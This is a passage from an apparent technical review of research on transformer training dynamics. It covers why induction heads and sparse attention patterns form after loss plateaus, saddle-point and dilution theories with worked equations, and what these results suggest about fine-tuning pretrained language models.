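The researchers built a small mathematical model in which two mechanisms share two parts and each has one part of its own. In this model, the faster mechanism fades only if the slower one eventually performs better, which suggested a way to make the temporary strategy last. The original data used different drawings of the same character in the context and the query, which makes matching harder. When the researchers used the identical drawing in both places, the trained network kept relying on the context. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, but that comparison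 is less conclusive because the ordinary run had not completely lost the ability to use the context in the time available.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tests more directly whether learning speed determines which mechanism a model develops. Its models either memorised the training data or developed an induction head, depending on how varied the data were, with a sharp threshold between the two outcomes. Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit moved this threshold, even though the architecture was unchanged.

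### What this suggests about fine-tuning

A pretrained model already has heads that attend to previous tokens, match and copy. If it lacks only one part of a new skill, fine-tuning resembles a clamped run, and the missing part should form quickly and without a plateau. If it lacks several parts that depend on one another, a plateau is more likely. This account would fit the many heads that Singh and colleagues could reuse with little change to their weights, and the instruction-following heads of Sun and colleagues, whose function changed mainly because their inputs had changed.

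None of these experiments fine-tuned a language model, so applying their results to fine-tuning is an inference. The closest one switched to new data after the lasting strategy had formed, and the existing parts blocked the new strategy. A base model's heads are also less precise than ideal clamps. To test the inference, one could take a skill that fine-tuning adds to a language model, clamp the attention pattern of one emergent head from the first step, and see whether the rest of the skill forms sooner.

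### Evidence from larger models

The experiments above used tiny networks and versions of essentially one task, labelling an item from labelled examples. The researchers also chose the parts. Clamping a part requires knowing what it would output if it worked perfectly. This was feasible for an induction head because its steps were already known, but nobody has a comparable description of reasoning heads. The agreement between the three-part accounts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all start from the same description of an induction head.

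Some evidence suggests that the parts depend on one another in larger models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing eight or nine previous-token heads cut accuracy on repeated random text from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while zeroing random heads did not reduce it. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but zeroing random heads also cut it to 1.3%. Accuracy was low to begin with in all three models, and although the test shows that trained models need these heads, it does not show whether their absence delays learning.

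Other experiments change the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, gave certain tokens more or less weight in the loss of a language model with 3 million parameters. More weight made induction heads form sooner and become stronger, and suppressing the tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores jumped. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples from the period of the jump. A sudden supply of useful data is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Interactions between parts could still explain the jump, but these results don't establish that they do.

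*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed copying throughout the training of models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters by leaving selected tokens out of the loss. This removes a reason to learn a part, whereas clamping supplies the part. Clamping may be practical at this scale. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as the same test on a saved checkpoint, but their clamped models needed far fewer steps.

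## Experiments on how hard it is to learn where to attend

A mechanism can also form late because an attention head has to find a few useful tokens among many. Untrained attention is close to uniform, so in a context of 500 tokens, each token gets about 0.2% of a head's attention. If only one token matters, its content barely affects the output, so the training signal to attend to it more is weak. This explanation is compatible with the one based on interacting parts, since the attention pattern is one of the parts that later steps depend on. It also predicts that the plateau will lengthen as the context grows and vanish if researchers supply the right attention pattern.

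### Inside the plateau

Gopalani and Hu's one-head transformer, trained to add neighbouring numbers, also had to copy the first number of each list as its first output. During the plateau, the model got the first output right and most of the others wrong. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the one that followed, and the residual stream vectors at different output positions had become nearly parallel after the attention layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The vectors entering the layer were not nearly parallel. This is to be expected if the head doesn't yet discriminate between inputs, since it then adds much the same mixture of them at every position.

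The researchers also tracked the share of the head's attention that fell on the right inputs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, starting while the loss was still almost flat. To test whether attention was holding the model back, they intervened during training.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the right inputs by 10 from the first step | Faster learning, and similarity peaked at about 0.6 |
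| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 | Much longer plateau |
| Start with the attention weights and embeddings of a finished model, and train the rest | No significant plateau |
| Start with a finished model's MLP, and train the rest | Plateau remained |
| Start with a finished model's embeddings and output layer, and train the rest | Plateau remained |

Learning where to attend takes most of the training time in this task. The softmax in the attention layer, which other researchers had blamed for plateaus, can't be the only cause, because the main experiments left it out and still showed plateaus.

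The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between vectors at successive output tokens rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many outputs repeated a single token. In OLMo 2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These models therefore go through a similar early state, but Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on attention to test whether it was the cause. They also did not explain why attention is slow to learn.

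### A model simple enough to solve

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, proposed an answer using a task with one relevant token. The input is $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers each, and the right output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. The model takes a weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by a matrix of its own, so it must learn both the weights and the matrix. Under mild assumptions, training depends on two quantities that start at zero: $w$, how far the model's matrix has moved towards the right one, and $\Delta a$, how far the last token's attention score exceeds the others. Early in training,

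$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + \Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}.$$

At first only $w$ can grow, and it grows slowly because the last token has just $1/T$ of the attention. Attention can't improve until $w$ is above zero, since a token that has no useful effect on the output isn't worth attending to. After that, each quantity speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly. The time needed to cut the loss by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is

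$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right).$$

Doubling the input length $T$ therefore slightly more than doubles the duration of the plateau, as does quadrupling $d$. Simulations matched this closely, with a plateau duration proportional to $T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$.

The full equations also account for Gopalani and Hu's lopsided results. If attention is right from the start, $w$ moves towards its target immediately and there is no plateau. If the matrix is right from the start and only attention has to be learned, the weight on the last token starts at $1/T$ and grows at a rate close to the square of its current value, so a plateau of roughly $T$ time units remains.

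In a standard transformer with two layers of four heads, the plateau also lasted longer as $T$ and $d$ grew, but the exponents were 0.80 for $T$ and 1.29 for $d$, and both changed with the optimiser and the architecture. The theory predicts the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

Zucchet and colleagues then tested a task that calls for an induction head. The model sees a list of pairs, then the first item of one pair, and must give the second. The training time needed to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the list made it almost five times as long. They suspect that the exponent is so high because two attention layers must each find a narrow pattern and each one's progress depends on the other's, so the two difficulties multiply. The two patterns formed at the same time.

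### Attention can be the bottleneck without coming first

In this toy model, the output matrix has to change before attention can, although attention causes the delay. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) proved a stronger version of this result for a one-head model that must decide whether strings of varying length contain a particular symbol, without being told which symbol.

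Training only the attention weights fails for at least one choice of symbol, and so does training only the output layer. Taking one step on attention, starting from uniform, and then training the output layer for any length of time also fails. Training succeeds with one step on the output layer, then one step on attention, then further training of the output layer. Attention can't reliably learn which symbol to favour from an output layer that has learned nothing about the target. This order also beat the alternatives in most of the other small tasks tested.

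The output layers can also learn too fast relative to attention when the dataset is fixed. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proposes this as a cause of grokking on modular addition, because once the MLP has memorised the training answers, the loss is so small that the attention layer gets almost no signal. A penalty that steered attention towards the right inputs sped up generalisation. Steering it towards the attention pattern of an already trained model worked nearly as well.

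### Context length, sparsity and the number of heads

Baherwani and colleagues found in their Pythia experiments that attention patterns from later checkpoints gave earlier checkpoints an ability. They then turned to synthetic tasks where the right pattern is known exactly. In the first task, the model sees 16 binary cells and must predict 16 more. Each new cell depends on three of the original cells and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The choice of three stays fixed throughout training.

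A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task in jumps, each an abrupt fall in the loss on one output cell. During one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to covering between them the three inputs relevant to that cell. The order and timing of the jumps varied with the random starting point. When the researchers biased every head's attention scores towards the relevant inputs, the loss fell smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant inputs per cell instead of three, a model without the bias made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with it learned the task in under 1,000.

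This test is unusually harsh because knowing two of the three inputs gives no information about the answer. In ordinary text, a head that attends to roughly the right place usually helps a little, so the jumps may be less abrupt.

The difficulty also depended on how many inputs mattered. With 8 cells, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, patterns in which about half the inputs mattered were the hardest. With 32, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except patterns in which one input or all of them mattered. The number of possible patterns probably explains part of this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 inputs from 16, 12,870 to choose 8 from 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 from 32, but only one way to choose them all.

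A second task varied the length of the context while keeping the attention pattern equally simple. Each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, according to one of 256 rules that the model must infer from earlier rows. Longer rows gave longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bias, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length. Each batch had the same number of tokens, so longer rows also meant fewer sequences per step, which could explain some of the delay.

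More heads helped in both tasks. With total width fixed at 128, a model with 128 heads of size one learned the first task quickly but was slower on the second, where a head probably needs room to store information about the rule. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads mean more chances of finding one.

Heads don't always search independently, though. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a one-layer, three-head model to predict a token from the previous twelve. Those twelve tokens were split into three groups of four, and some groups influenced the prediction more than others. All three heads first attended to the most influential group. Then one head moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. When all the heads' attention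 weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the first pattern. Smaller training sets also led to fewer stages. Independent search is more plausible in Baherwani and colleagues' first task, where all output cells matter equally.

Some of the difficulty comes from the attention mechanism itself. Baherwani and colleagues also tried MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned table of how positions mix. It learned the first task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the second. Both tasks use patterns defined by position, whereas an induction head chooses its target by content, and the researchers caution that content-based patterns may behave differently.

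### Repetition shortens the wait

In Zucchet and colleagues' toy model, a relevant token that appears four times in the context gets four times as much attention at the start, and the plateau is about a quarter as long. Repeating a token across training examples also helps. Suppose that the relevant position holds the same special vector in a fraction $p$ of examples. The plateau is then proportional to

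$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}.$$

With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, that is a quarter of its length without repetition. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, which makes attending to that position useful. Better attention then helps the model learn about all the other vectors.

On the list-of-pairs task, repetition within the context made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across examples made it up to twice as fast, even when the test data had no repeats. Too much repetition led to shortcuts. For example, if the queried item usually appears several times in the list, the model can give the most frequent answer.

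Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the corresponding conditions in real text. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch sizes and context lengths, added published Pythia checkpoints, and recorded when the best induction head's attention score began to climb. The number of training steps before that point was well described by

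$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ the number of tokens per sequence. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Xu's later date for Pythia 1B is compatible with this, because the formula gives the start of the climb.

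Longer contexts delayed learning in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, but here they made it happen earlier. The disagreement comes partly from whether training is measured in steps or tokens. By this formula, doubling the context length cuts the number of steps by about 35% but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Aoyama and colleagues also point out that a longer stretch of natural text contains more repeated word pairs, whereas a longer list in the recall task only adds distractors. Their models formed no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. At a fixed context length, raising the share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads stronger, but they began forming at about the same time.

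They then generated text while controlling two properties, frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often a token A recurs after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B follows again when it does. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. According to the boundary they fitted, induction heads form only above a reliability of about 16% when such recurrences make up 90% of tokens, 37% when they make up 10%, and 89% when they make up 1%. Each token in the text also had to affect the next. Otherwise, no head developed the induction attention pattern, even at 90% frequency and 90% reliability, although some other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour. A skewed, word-like frequency distribution and word categories made a difference only near the boundary.

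Larger batches made induction heads form earlier, but the final loss got worse beyond 64 sequences per batch, probably because the model received fewer updates in total.

### Rare tasks that small models keep forgetting

Repetition can help only if the model retains something from one occurrence to the next. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that small models often don't. They started with a simplified network that learns 32 regression tasks at once, each appearing at a different frequency, and can represent only a limited number of features. The optimal solution keeps the features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task.

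Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying importance by frequency gives the common task's first four features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing of the rare task, although it could represent the task easily. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

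To observe the forgetting directly, the researchers repeatedly withheld the rare task for a while, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task after each batch and lost it again as training on the common tasks resumed. Larger ones kept part of what they had learned and built on it. Once a network has learned its common tasks well, they produce only small updates, which overwrite less of what it has learned about the rare task.

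Huang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters by inserting artificial tasks into ordinary pretraining text. In one task, models compared two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. Examples appeared at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the task when examples were rarest, and they also did well on pairs left out of training. Spacing the examples further apart raised the loss even when the total number was unchanged.

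The researchers then measured interference in the first-layer MLP neurons most involved in the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped by chance with the direction the task needed, whereas in the 1-billion-parameter model they had almost no component in that direction. This interference occurs in shared MLP neurons and would remain even if every head already attended to the right tokens. Huang and colleagues tested two artificial tasks and present their account as a complement to other explanations of why larger models learn more.

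### Learning facts, then fine-tuning on new ones

Attention and storage both matter when a model learns facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned which answers were common, such as which cities appeared as birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued at the level expected without any knowledge of individuals, and the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The model learned individual people's attributes only after this plateau.

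To study the plateau, the researchers saved checkpoints from one training run, then trained a new model from scratch with its attention patterns fixed to those of a checkpoint. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones, and the first model's attention to the person's name grew over the same period. Until the model attends to the name, an error in predicting a birthplace produces little useful correction at the name's position, where the model could store the fact. The same three phases appeared when the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, so models without attention heads must also learn to route information before they can learn from it.

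Uneven data helped here too. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, because the model could learn the routing from the frequent names and use it for the rest. But it took longer to learn the rare people. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone gave the best results.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its knowledge of the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed very stable throughout, so comparing attention heads before and after this fine-tuning would have shown almost nothing of what changed. A small MLP with no attention layers reproduced the main effects, so the damage probably comes from new associations overwriting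 old ones in the MLPs.

In all these tasks, supplying the right attention pattern removes most or all of the delay, which is good evidence that the delay came from having to find the pattern. But these models began with random weights and nearly uniform attention, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that may already have the patterns a new skill needs. The biography model, for example, already had working attention but still learned new people slowly.

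Learning is harder to predict when a skill needs an attention pattern the base model lacks. The heads would already attend to something else instead of starting from uniform attention, and an established pattern can slow learning more than an untrained one. In the biography experiment, this happened with patterns copied from steps 500 and 1,000, when the model was attending to the type of attribute instead of the name. On the other hand, Baherwani and colleagues pretrained four 160-million-parameter models on synthetic sequences before giving them ordinary text, and these models learned to repeat earlier phrases sooner than models trained from scratch. The synthetic pretraining didn't consistently help them continue numbered lists, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary because they had four runs per condition and the runs varied widely.

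## Theories of training that predict plateaus and sudden drops

A model that lacks a component or an attention pattern may learn it immediately or only after a long delay, depending on its initial weights. Several groups have derived the length of this delay from the training equations, and most of their explanations involve a saddle point in the loss.

### Why training slows near a saddle point

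The loss is like the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the model's weights. Gradient descent moves the weights downhill, faster where the slope is steeper. At a saddle point the ground is level, but it falls in some directions and rises in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. Weights exactly at the saddle would never move. Weights near it move slowly because the slope is close to zero, then speed up as they get further away, so the loss curve shows a plateau followed by a drop.

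The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product should equal 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2 .$$

At $a = b = 0$ the slope of the loss is zero. The loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if their signs differ, so this point is a saddle. Changing only one weight leaves the loss the same, because the product stays at zero. In a circuit, $a$ might stand for how well a head finds the right token, and $b$ for how well later components use what it copies.

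Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

If $a = b$, the product $u = ab$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{u\,(1-u_0)}{u_0\,(1-u)},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting product and $t$ the time needed to reach $u$. From $u_0 = 0.0001$, the product reaches 10% of its target at time 3.5 and 90% at time 5.7. Over the first of these stretches the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.41, and over the second it falls to 0.005. Nothing special happens at time 3.5. The product has been growing at a steady exponential rate from the start, but it was too small to affect the loss. Each tenfold cut in the starting product adds about 1.15 to the wait, so the delay grows with the logarithm of how small the weights are.

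### Starting with a half-built mechanism

Fine-tuning doesn't start near zero. The same equations show how much the starting point matters:

| Starting $a$ and $b$ | Starting product | Starting loss | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.65 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.51 and −0.49 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 5.6 |

With both weights at half their final value, there is almost no plateau, and the loss falls at 95% of its maximum speed from the start. The third row matters most for emergent heads. The product of the weights is zero, so this model performs no better than one at the saddle, but it learns quickly because one weight is already in place. A base model that fails completely at a skill could therefore already have half the mechanism. In the last row, one weight has the wrong sign. The weights move towards the saddle,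 stall there and then leave, which takes about as long as starting with both weights near zero.

This illustrates how a mechanism that pretraining has partly built could switch on quickly in fine-tuning. It isn't a result about language models, and nobody has measured the equivalents of $a$ and $b$ for an emergent head. It is consistent with the experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which clamping parts of an induction circuit shortened or removed the plateau.

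### Adding one head at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many units, such as neurons or attention heads. A model with eight heads can copy the best one-head solution by using one head and setting the other seven to zero, or by making all eight identical and sharing the output among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the larger model's loss is also level at such a point. The point is usually a saddle, because using another head would lower the loss.

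They also prove that identical heads stay identical under gradient flow, and that heads at zero stay at zero. So heads that are nearly identical or nearly zero can make a large model behave like a smaller one for a long time. Training then passes from one saddle to the next. On each plateau, the model is close to the best solution for a certain number of heads, and during each drop it starts using one more head, or sometimes a few.

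For this to happen, some parts have to grow much faster than others. In a two-layer linear network, the data cause the difference, because weights grow fastest along the direction in which inputs and outputs are most strongly correlated. In linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax, the random starting weights cause it. Growth there resembles $dv/dt = v^2$, so larger weights grow disproportionately faster. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second has reached only 0.038 when the first reaches 1, so the first head's weight has gone from 25% larger to 26 times as large.

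Zhang and colleagues simulated both kinds of network and found that they respond differently to the same change:

| Change | Delay caused by data (linear network) | Delay caused by starting weights (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| All patterns in the data equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |
| Larger random starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

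More heads help in linear attention because the largest starting values then lie closer together, so the next head follows sooner. Baherwani and colleagues suggest instead that extra heads are extra chances to find a pattern. Neither explanation predicts Aoyama and colleagues' finding that a language model's size made no significant difference to when induction heads began to form, although larger models usually have more heads.

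With the softmax included, both causes can operate in the same model. In the one-layer transformer that Yüksel and colleagues trained, the data determined the order in which the heads learned the three groups of tokens. When the researchers made the groups equally important, the model learned one first and then the other two together. The starting weights controlled when the heads separated. For a simplified version, they proved that heads whose weights start within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other stay close for a time that grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

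They also found that, during the separation, the departing head begins to learn what to do with the second group of tokens while it is still attending to the first, which adds an error to the prediction. The remaining heads learn the opposite of that error and cancel it until the departing head's attention has moved. Ablating the remaining heads at that checkpoint would remove this correction as well as their main contribution.

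*Focus and Dilution* (2026) adds a reason why attention lags behind. It analyses a model whose weights start at a small size $\varepsilon$. All weights except the query and key weights settle into a simple structure within a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The query and key weights stay about as small as they began during this time, because the loss has no slope with respect to attention at zero.

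### In-context n-grams

An $n$-gram model predicts each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied transformers on sequences each drawn from a new random $n$-gram model, so the transformer has to work out the rule from the sequence itself. A good method is to find earlier occurrences of the last $n-1$ tokens and count what came next. Simpler methods match fewer tokens. When a transformer learned the 4-gram version, its loss plateaued at the levels of these simpler methods.

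To explain this, the researchers built each simpler method into the weights of a two-layer transformer. In the full solution, one first-layer head fetches the previous token, another fetches the one before that, and so on. The second layer then compares the histories. The simpler methods switch off the heads that reach furthest back and remove the parts of the second layer that would read them.

The gradient at such a point is an average, over many texts, of the prediction error multiplied by the effect of a small change in each weight. No small change to one weight can make the missing token available, because the head that fetches it is off and the second layer does not read the slot that head writes to. Only errors predictable from the tokens the model already uses can contribute to the average, and the simpler method has already removed those. The gradient is therefore close to zero although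 the loss is still high. This is another case of the two-factor problem, in which the factors are the switched-off head and the layer that should read it.

In the experiment on sequences where the last two tokens matter, both first-layer heads began with uniform attention. Both then attended to the previous token during a plateau, and finally the second head moved to the token before it. Yüksel and colleagues saw a similar duplication and split in their one-layer model.

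The proof has two important gaps. It holds only as the sequences become infinitely long and the weights infinitely large, while the experiment used sequences of 32 tokens. It also describes the loss landscape without showing which path training takes through it. Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a solution matching only the token two places back is also a resting point. That token is just as informative as the previous one in this task, so the landscape alone can't explain why both heads learned to use the previous token first.

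### How long an induction head takes to form

Muşat and colleagues' result on induction heads looks similar but has a different cause. Every weight in their model starts at exactly zero, but the starting point is not a saddle. Training begins at once because the output step gets a useful signal even from untrained attention. The delay comes from dilution, since untrained attention is spread over the whole context.

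With $N$ labelled items, the training signal shrinks as $1/N$ for the output step and as $1/N^2$ for the matching step. Doubling the number of items therefore doubles the wait for the output step and quadruples it for the other two steps. Zucchet and colleagues' model of a single relevant token also starts with a weak but nonzero slope.

Plateaus caused by saddles and by dilution look alike on a loss curve but respond to different changes. Smaller starting weights lengthen a saddle plateau, but they can't lengthen the dilution plateau in Muşat and colleagues' model, where the weights already start at zero. A longer context lengthens a dilution plateau, although in Aoyama and colleagues' language models it made induction heads form after fewer steps. Muşat and colleagues suggest that natural text, where related items occur in clusters, has a shorter effective context than its length implies.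 That might reconcile the two results, though they haven't tested it.

Both kinds of delay can happen without a change in the training data. In the two-weight example, the target is 1 throughout. Another experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is consistent with this. It replaced the most influential training samples from the steps when induction heads formed with influential samples from earlier or later in the run. The replacements also worked, and all did better than random samples.

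### Heads that start together and then specialise

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) keep the softmax but simplify nearly everything else. Each input is a sequence of random tokens, and one token at an unknown position also carries a signal. The model has to return that token. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, and the mixture varies from sequence to sequence. Each head has one learned vector, scores every token by its similarity to that vector, and returns a weighted average of the tokens. The model's answer is the plain average of the heads' outputs.

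In the main example, the signal has two components, one with a constant sign and one whose sign flips at random. All the heads first align with the constant component, which takes about one unit of time. They can't learn the flipping component together, because it averages to zero. One head has to specialise in its positive form and another in its negative form, but nothing pushes identical heads in different directions. In a simulation with tokens of 10,000 numbers each, the heads did not split until about time 10.

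This second wait is the time training takes to escape a saddle. Sagitova and colleagues prove that it grows with the logarithm of the token size $D$. Their numerical results also suggest that for large $D$ it becomes predictable and proportional to $\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the starting weights. By that formula, tokens a hundred times larger would make the wait before the split only 50% longer. When the signal has several varying components, the heads learn the most variable one first, and they learn equally variable ones at the same time.

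Specialisation leaves some heads with little use, and in this model they do harm because a head's attention always adds up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant therefore still outputs a mixture of noise. If the signal can point in opposite directions, no setting of the ordinary softmax heads removes this error completely. The researchers tried one variant in which a head's attention can add up to less than 1 and another that normalises all the heads jointly. Both can silence an unhelpful head, and both did better than ordinary softmax when the signal could point in opposite directions.

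Whether redundant heads do any harm depends on the rest of the network. Sagitova and colleagues note that such heads are harmless in a related model of in-context regression. A full transformer also has value matrices, output matrices and MLPs, which can partly learn to ignore a useless head. This is one reason the model may not explain why removing emergent heads sometimes raised benchmark scores in Park and colleagues' experiments, although the two findings are compatible.

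### Signs of saddle escape in line breaking

Most of the evidence so far comes from models designed for the theory. The line-break study looks for a saddle in a transformer that has learned a more natural task. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters it has written in a line of fixed-width text. The model represents the count as a position along a curve in its activations, and attention heads use that curve to estimate how much room is left.

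In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari (2026) trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text and tracked how such a curve formed. The model became accurate abruptly, at the same time as the curve formed. Early in training, ablating the directions that later carry the character count had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, ablating them did more and more damage.

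Chaudhari reports three signs of saddle escape. The attention weights changed along only a few directions (a low-rank update), the loss briefly had a direction of negative curvature, and smaller starting weights slowed the transition. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues had predicted the low-rank update in *Transformers Learn through Gradual Rank Increase* (2023), where they proved that the difference between a transformer's trained and initial weights gains rank step by step. Their proof assumes diagonal weight matrices and small starting weights, but they also saw the effect in experiments without those assumptions.

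The negative curvature is weaker evidence than it seems. Under gradient flow, the loss can fall faster and faster only while it curves downwards along the path, so any plateau that ends in an accelerating drop will show negative curvature there, whether or not a saddle caused it. The effect of the starting weights is more informative, because a delay that comes purely from dilution doesn't need small weights. A sharper test would be to check whether each tenfold reduction in the starting scale lengthens the delay by the same amount, as it does in the two-weight example.

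### How far the assumptions are from language models

The theories simplify different things, so no single shortcut is responsible for all the plateaus. But none of them analyses the training of a complete transformer:

| Analysis | Attention | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No softmax, two layers | Mostly small random weights |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Softmax, depends on position only, one layer | Nearly identical heads |
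| Muşat and colleagues | Softmax, one head in each of two layers | All weights zero |
| Varre and colleagues | Softmax, first layer depends on position only | None, since the analysis covers only the landscape |
| Sagitova and colleagues | Softmax, one learned vector per head, one layer | Random vectors, nearly unaligned with the signal |

Most of these analyses also assume plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a tiny gradient doesn't always produce a tiny step. This could shorten the plateau near a saddle, but Varre and colleagues still saw plateaus when they trained their transformer with Adam.

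The assumption of small starting weights is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus became less distinct as they increased the scale of the random starting weights, and large random weights generally produced no saddle-to-saddle pattern. But plateaus can still appear when training doesn't start near a saddle. When they started a linear network with large weights that had only a few independent directions, the loss fell immediately and the plateaus came later. When those weights already had as many directions as the task needed, the loss fell without a plateau. A pretrained model is more like these cases than like a network near zero, so one would expect fine-tuning to start without a plateau and perhaps reach one later, if it needs something the base model lacks.

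Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, point out that much of the theory assumes small, uninformative starting weights, and they analyse fine-tuning directly. Their network predicts a number from many input features, and each feature's coefficient is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight example. Pretraining has given some features a non-zero coefficient. In the limit they study, fine-tuning immediately refits the useful inherited features whose signs are right. Features that pretraining missed enter later, in jumps. Features with the wrong sign first drop to zero and then have twice as far to go as the missing ones.

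In this limit, the presence and sign of an inherited coefficient matter, but its size hardly does. Training also puts little pressure on the network to remove inherited features that the new task doesn't need, and some of them can stay when the data is noisy. Both results are consistent with the finding that old circuits mostly survive fine-tuning. But the network has no attention, and its input features are independent. A "feature" here is also just an input that the researchers defined in advance, which is much simpler than a head's role.

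In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of network and found that the scale of its weights before pretraining determines whether fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features unchanged, refines them, or learns new ones with no help from pretraining. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its features, which helped when the new task needed only some of them. The same settings also had effects in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The researchers measured accuracy after fine-tuning, not the timing of changes during it, so there is still no theory that predicts when a head changes as a transformer is fine-tuned.

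## Bayesian and statistical theories of sudden change

The saddle theories explain a delay by following the weights through training. Bayesian and statistical theories instead predict which solution is favoured for a given amount of data, without modelling the path to it. A solution can be favoured because it fits the data well or because many weight settings produce it. As the number of examples grows, fit matters more relative to the number of settings. If the favoured solution changes at a particular dataset size, networks trained on slightly less and slightly more data than that will end up with different mechanisms.

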